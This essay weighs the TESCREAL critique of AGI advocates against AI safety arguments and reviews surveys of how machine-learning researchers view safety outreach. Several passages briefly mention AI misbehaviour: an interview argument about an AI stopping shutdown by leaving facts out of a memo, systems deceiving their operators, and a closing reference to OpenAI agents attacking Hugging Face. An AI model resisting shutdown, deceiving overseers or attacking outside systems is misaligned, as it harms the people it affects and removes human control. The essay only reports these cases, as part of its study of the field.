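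Gebru's engineering argument may also help the existential-risk camp more than she would like. If engineers can't properly test today's all-purpose systems, a far more capable one should be more worrying, and someone who fears extinction could accept her whole argument as a reason not to build AGI.

### What the ancestry proves

A belief's origin doesn't show whether it is false. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which researchers can use to find racial bias in an algorithm. Huxley's opinions about breeding are not evidence about whether people could lose control of an AGI, which depends on how the system works and who supervises it.

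The history has more to do with whether the public can trust the backers of AGI. OpenAI says its AGI will benefit all of humanity, so the public has good reason to ask what its backers think of other people. Torres found messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Torres also says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

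These are good reasons to distrust particular people and institutions. But Gebru and Torres say the attitudes are "pervasive" in the community, and a collection of ugly quotations can't show how common they are, though a survey might.

At the Truthdig event, Gebru conceded that the "REAL" part of the acronym (Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) does not have to be transhumanist, though longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists to her. She suggested that all seven ideologies share a utilitarian urge to maximise something. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential but said that a person could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without it. Since the link to eugenics is through transhumanism, an effective altruist who started out buying malaria nets and later came to fear AI may have no connection to Galton except through the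 people they associate with.

The argument is weakest where it links these attitudes to present harms. A company that wants to save money will underpay data labelers and skip checking five billion images, whatever its founders think about posthumans. The ideology could still explain why investors put so much money into AGI, but to blame it for these harms, Gebru and Torres would need to show that companies without it behave better.

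### How alike are AGI's advocates?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) warn in *Unsocial Intelligence* that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is". This objection comes from within AI ethics, not from defenders of AGI. They presented the paper at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. In it they review the criticism of general-intelligence tests as racist and ableist, and they want democratic participation in deciding what kinds of machine intelligence to build.

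Their evidence is the variety of definitions of AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether it could walk into an average American home and make coffee. Another group of researchers excluded physical tasks and objected to defining AGI by economic value alone. Each choice expresses a view of which abilities matter. People with such different goals could still share a history, so this doesn't refute the genealogy, but it makes it hard to infer people's values from their desire for AGI. Gebru and Torres rely on the same disagreement when they argue that nobody can test for AGI.

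Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list Yann LeCun among the sceptics of AGI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Galactica, so a company can build an unscoped system while its most prominent scientist doubts the idea of AGI.

The best-known reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the concept of TESCREAL can help a confused outsider. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find rather similar because both believe in elections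 and free speech.

Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the shared background of a conversation for a "monolithic" ideology. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres also emphasizes thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's claim that torturing one person is better than giving an unimaginable number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant puzzles and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these.

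Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. But Brennan later says the dispute is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. These explanations contradict each other, and the first is more convincing. Brennan does not answer the paper's argument about unscoped systems, which depends least on the bundle.

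Eli Sennesh and James Hughes went further on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. The funding and friendships that Gebru and Torres describe are mostly public and don't require a plot, though the conspiracy charge would be fair against a claim that the seven movements secretly act together. The movements' tenets may conflict, but members of a single movement can also contradict each other.

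The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the concept highly polemical and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address the missing history. Gebru and Torres give a better answer in the paper, where they write that the ideologies drive the race "even though not everyone associated with the goal" of AGI subscribes to them. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and pay for the work, so it can be true even if many people working under them disagree with the ideologies.

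Gebru hasn't always been so careful. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet in which she wrote that Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her reasons were that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. If that is enough, the label applies equally to people who belong to the movement and people who were only persuaded by its arguments. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes how this reasoning leads some AI ethics researchers to think the ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research in general.

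### "Two sides of the same coin"

Bender and Hanna reach a similar conclusion with much less history. In *The AI Con* (2025), they describe "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems, as "two sides of the same coin". They argue that both groups believe AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will be good for people "if we play our cards right". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney repeated the passage in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (September 2026) for readers alarmed by the latest warnings. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argues that doomerism is another kind of hype, because saying a system could kill everyone is also a way of saying that it is very powerful.

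Torres argues that effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and effective altruists both imagine a utopia in which people become digital and immortal and colonise space. In Torres's view, the two groups differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page quotes Torres as calling their visions of the future "more or less identical".

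The point about inevitability applies well to the companies. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the common assumption that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will, and argues that this assumption gives governments an excuse to do nothing. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that present AGI as the next in a series of historical ages, which hides the fact that particular firms and investors chose to build it. Elon Musk is a strong example for Bender and Hanna, since he signed the 2023 pause letter and founded the AI company xAI about three months later.

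Yudkowsky is a much worse fit. He considers doom from near-term AGI more or less certain, and he has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. He proposes an international ban on AGI, so he can't think it is inevitable. He does share half of the belief that Bender and Hanna describe, since he expects AGI to be autonomous and powerful. But the other half, that AGI is inevitable, is the one that matters to a government deciding whether to allow it at all.

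The critics have several answers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the TESCREAL paper, refers to "temporary calls to stop AGI development" and argues that the threat of apocalypse drives members of the bundle to develop AGI first. Hanna told KQED that many people who work on alignment have jobs in the industry, and that only "a very narrow segment" would say no to building AI. Her example was *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in one of which everyone dies. In the transcript, she says its lead author works at OpenAI, but that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left the company in 2024, before the scenario came out.

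Hanna is right about much of the field. Bostrom, for example, has argued that people should still build an aligned AGI. But the critics' only answer to people who want an indefinite halt is to point to a shared hope for the distant future, which has little bearing on what anyone should do now. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question, Torres and Yudkowsky are closer to each other than either is to Sam Altman.

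### Is the power of AI mostly hype?

Calling the warnings hype makes most sense if the systems are much weaker than their builders say. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin" or, in their view, nonexistent. Gebru, according to Democracy Now!, considers claims of existential risk "overblown". She told Duran that she spends her time telling journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". She said that when they ask how she knows, she thinks they are asking the wrong person, meaning that whoever predicts a machine god has to supply the proof.

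Bender's more basic objection, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers protein folding, chess, translation and matching photographs of faces, and she thinks grouping them helps companies suggest that one machine can do everything.

Events in November 2026 count heavily against the idea that AI's powers are mostly hype. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude also writes prose and software, so one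 system can do many of the jobs that Bender thinks marketing has lumped together.

On the same day METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR found the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software work.

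Some of the critics' claims are consistent with this. Gebru can still call a model unreliable if it fails half the time. Whether language models understand anything is a separate question. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that both Bender and Mitchell have written updates on it this year. The proof even gives some support to the argument about unscoped systems. Mathematicians could trust it because the task was precisely defined and a computer could check the answer, but most of the work companies want AI to do has no such check.

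The results don't by themselves establish a risk of extinction either. A system could prove any number of theorems and stay entirely under its operators' control. Anyone claiming such a risk must also argue that a system would act against people and that people could not stop it. But critics can no longer ignore that argument on the grounds that the machines are too weak to matter.

A group of mathematicians has already criticised the companies without that assumption. In the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, they complained that no human could understand the proof or take responsibility for it. They also wrote that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct, a doubt that the Lean check addressed a day later. They accused AI companies of using such milestones as publicity,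 much as Bender and Hanna would. But they also described the programs as "instruments of power in scientific research" and asked for democratic oversight of the companies because the technology works.

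## How has the dispute affected safety outreach to machine-learning academics?

Nobody seems to have surveyed machine-learning researchers about whether Gebru, Bender or their allies changed how they think about AI safety. The available studies cover what researchers objected to before the 2023 break, what has worried them since, and who writes papers with whom. They suggest that many academics already disliked talk of extinction, for their own reasons, before the dispute became prominent.

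### What researchers objected to in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. About two-thirds worked in academia. The invitations did not mention AI safety, so they shouldn't have attracted people who already cared about it. But Gates roughly estimated that fewer than 5% of the people on the conference lists responded, and thought the sample leaned towards sociable people with time to spare.

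Gates put two arguments to them, using the example of an AI that runs a company. The alignment argument is that people can't write down everything they want from such a system, so it will pursue something slightly different, which could be dangerous. The shutdown argument is that the system will have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and might, for instance, leave awkward facts out of a memo to its supervisors.

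At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument accepted it and 58 rejected it, so some did both. Their common objections were mostly technical. They said engineers would solve the problem during normal development, companies would test systems before releasing them, or designers would choose a better objective. Some pointed out that people are badly aligned with each other too.

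The distraction argument was not a common objection. The closest objection, raised by 17 people, was that misuse by humans is a bigger problem. Of the 28 who discussed policy, four wanted a focus on near-term issues. Of the 41 who said what they would change about their colleagues' beliefs, 18 wanted more concern for ethics or safety, and 13 complained that AI was overhyped. These counts are rough because one person did most of the tagging and nobody checked it thoroughly.

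Researchers close to AI ethics weren't especially hostile either. The analysis grouped together 17 researchers in fairness, ethical AI, privacy, security and safety, and 82% of them accepted the alignment argument. Fewer than half accepted it in computer vision and in natural language processing, the field that *Stochastic Parrots* criticised. The group is too small and mixed to show what ethics scholars thought, but it gives no sign that people who worked on present harms had already rejected the case for alignment.

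Few interviewees wanted to work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 Gates asked, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or better incentives. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the interested share of the whole sample was probably lower. Some who declined said it wasn't their problem to solve, or that they would need to see examples in current systems.

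Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers about five months later, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or 12 people, said it had led them to do something new at work. Those 12 included none of the 13 who had expressed interest. Lasting effects were more common among people who had not accepted the alignment argument (about 60%) than among those who had (45%). Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, so the 51% is evidence that the long private interviews made an impression, but not that they persuaded anyone.

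### Which texts did they like?

In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns published a pilot study of introductions to AI safety. They asked 28 authors from machine-learning conferences how much they liked and agreed with each text, and how informative they found it. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* did best. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although effective altruists tended to like it.

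The researchers gave some of the reasons in their comments. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They wanted empirical evidence instead of speculation, and they wanted to hear from people who worked on AI. Bender and Hanna later made a similar complaint about thin evidence. But the study came out only four weeks after Gebru's essay in *Wired* and months before the 2023 letters, so the later dispute can't have caused their dislike. The recurring complaints also don't include the movement's funders or ideology, which are central to the ethics critique.

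A reader of the study pointed out that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Most of Steinhardt's series isn't about AI risk, so it may have done well because it avoided the subject that people disliked.

### What have researchers worried about since?

The project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*, which in October 2025 described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The 2023 survey led to headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who responded to the survey, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he regretted taking part, and called talk of extinction a smokescreen. He is a clear example of a machine-learning academic making the distraction argument, though he may not have got it from the critics.

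In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers a more open question, "What worries you most about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the survey of more than 4,000 people in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and believe it is the largest of its kind. Karanam, a member of the team, reports on 3,718 answers to the question in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The table gives a selection.

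| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Energy and resource use | 1.4% |
| Training data | 1.1% |

Karanam reasonably concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with the apocalypse. But respondents gave only their greatest worry. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, so the London survey doesn't contradict the one by AI Impacts.

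Few researchers named the critics' concerns in *Stochastic Parrots*, such as bias, energy use or training data, as their main worry either. Most seem to have agreed with neither side about what matters most, at least in 2024. The survey is more than two years old and came well before the AI agents of 2026.

Newer studies show a similar mixture. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose three concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), with dangerous capabilities close behind. These shares are higher than the 12.5% expected from random choice, but even the leading concerns were far from a consensus.

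Academics may be less worried than others about more advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews about AI that takes over AI research. Most participants saw serious risks. A smaller group, largely academics, thought it was possible but had little concern about it. The ethics critique might have influenced them, but so might working further from the companies' newest models.

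### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community, which looks like evidence of a deep split. They classed an author as "pure safety" if their papers matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if they matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. They then calculated the share of co-author links that joined two people from the same community.

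Suppose Ana and Ben work only on safety, Chloe and Dev work only on ethics, and Eli works on both. Ana has coauthored a paper with Ben, Chloe with Dev, and Ben with Chloe. Two of those three links are within one field, so the score is 67%. Eli has also coauthored papers with Ana and Dev. The score drops to 40% if Eli's two links count as crossing between fields, but stays at 67% if they are ignored.

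Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated mixed authors, who make up 51% of the people in their network. Their separate scores of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics combine to give the headline figure of 83.1% if one ignores every link to a mixed author, and the same calculation reproduces their scores after removing the best-connected authors. The headline figure therefore seems to describe only the half of authors who stick to one field. Those authors are separated, since only about half of their links would stay inside one field if they chose partners at random, but applying the 83.1% to everyone is misleading.

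The claim about bridges is weaker. According to the abstract, a small share of papers provides most of the bridging connections, but the detailed results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So the concentration has little to do with the divide between the fields and comes almost entirely from the network's shape, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

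They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors and 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were about as far from each other as from safety researchers.

None of this shows that hostility keeps people apart. Roytburg and Miller suggest two underlying causes: the distraction argument and a complaint that ethics researchers' recommendations are too vague for engineers to use. They don't test either cause or compare collaboration before and after 2023. Researchers usually write with people who share their laboratory and training, so some separation would exist even if nobody had argued about extinction.

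### Does talk of extinction put researchers off?

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who study both AI ethics and AI safety, argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that presenting AI safety as a project about existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. This framing could also make people who doubt the risk resist safety measures in general, and give the public the idea that safety research is only about extinction.

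This fits the complaints that Gates and Burns collected, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not measure exclusion or resistance. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found in searches up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and only a few discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, such as work on aircraft and medicines.

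The review's search method partly guaranteed this result. The search terms were variations of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" matches many papers about noisy data by people who may never have considered themselves AI safety researchers. The search also excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people concerned about extinction publish much of their work. The review shows that a broad definition of safety is available, but not that the narrow one drove anybody away.

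Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how mentioning extinction affects outreach to researchers. Organisers could do this fairly easily by sending out two versions of a workshop invitation, one that mentions extinction and one that doesn't, and recording who comes and what they work on a year later.

### Confrontation or bridging

In a later paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), they describe four ways in which people deal with the tension between the fields:

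- **Radical confrontation:** people try to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement:** people avoid the disagreement, often by saying they would rather focus on technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** people share conferences but keep to their own panels and agendas.
- **Critical bridging:** people work on common problems and are open about where they disagree.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging to confrontation. They say careless confrontation confuses and alienates newcomers and crowds out people with mixed or uncertain views. This would directly harm outreach, but they offer no interviews with newcomers and no count of how common each approach is. They accept that confrontation can be useful where compromise would lead to "ethics- or safety-washing". Gebru had a similar worry about "fig leaf" work at technology companies.

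One study compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, using 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of laboratories and research groups. Ethics papers were more likely to discuss injustice, facial recognition and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, while safety papers were more likely to discuss catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors and failures on unfamiliar data. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their studies, but safety researchers almost never did. Only safety researchers monitored models' chains of thought.

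The two fields also shared several concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and models that nobody can explain, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation so that someone can be held responsible after a system fails, while a safety researcher may want one to prevent the failure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the safety and ethics papers were becoming more similar, mainly because safety papers were moving towards the average ethics paper. If the dispute had driven the fields apart, one would expect the opposite. But they compared only titles and abstracts, and they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Both fields also now study the same language models, which could make their papers sound similar even if researchers' beliefs haven't changed.

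*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that researchers disagree about methods as well as risks. It draws on a survey of 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17 of them. The experts broadly agreed that research on human participants was valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and worked less often with other disciplines. Many participants also lacked time, money or access to people they could study. Researchers who agree about extinction risk could still struggle to work together if they trust different kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks or interviews.

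Bo and colleagues recruited participants mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), an organisation that brings the two fields together. Attendees are probably more open to the other side than most researchers are, so the study provides little evidence about those who don't attend.

### How has outreach changed?

Safety outreach has moved towards current systems and technical problems. After their pilot study, Gates and Burns recommended short technical primers, published papers, and lists of problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. Personal outreach also continued, and in February 2024 Gates advertised support calls for machine-learning professionals interested in AI safety.

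*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already framed safety in technical terms in 2016, and Gates and Burns were responding to what machine-learning researchers told them, so the technical framing is hard to attribute to the critics. The ethics critique may have given organisers another reason to keep that framing.

The critics can more plausibly take credit for broadening the definition of safety. Bo and colleagues say that the field expanded to include technical governance and system safety in response to criticism of its ideology and its narrow focus on technology. System safety covers the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine itself. But the two papers they cite for system safety date from 2022 and 2023, and most of the criticism they cite is later. Some of the broadening probably came from researchers who already thought this way.

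Shared venues are the clearest change. Roytburg and Miller welcome IASEAI but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, which is close to the coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe. Roytburg and Miller propose joint workshops that would require technical and social scientists to write together, as well as shared benchmarks. A single benchmark might, for example, test whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly.

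### The case against softening the message

Outreach that doesn't mention extinction may recruit people to what those who fear it consider the wrong problems. A researcher who hears only about noisy data may spend a career on it, which would do little to stop a system that deceives its operators. One reader of Gates and Burns's study raised this possibility about gentler introductions. Gates's interviews are somewhat consistent with this concern. Of those who expected AGI, 22% were interested in alignment or already working on it, compared with none of those who thought AGI would never happen. However, Gates rarely asked the second group about their interest.

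Softening the message could also make the movement less trustworthy. If organisers fear extinction but advertise only reliability, more academics will get involved without asking about the ideology behind the work, like the professors who took FTX money, and the critics will be right to complain. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop was at least open about its interest in existential risk.

Another disadvantage of a very broad definition of safety is that companies can use it to relabel ordinary product improvements as safety work. This would bother Gebru as much as it would bother people who fear extinction.

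Organisers now have less need to choose between discussing current systems and discussing loss of control. Some of Gates's interviewees in 2022 wanted examples from existing AI before they would consider alignment research. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is now such an example. Safety researchers can use it to explain how people might lose control of a more capable system, and ethics researchers can use it to ask why OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards.
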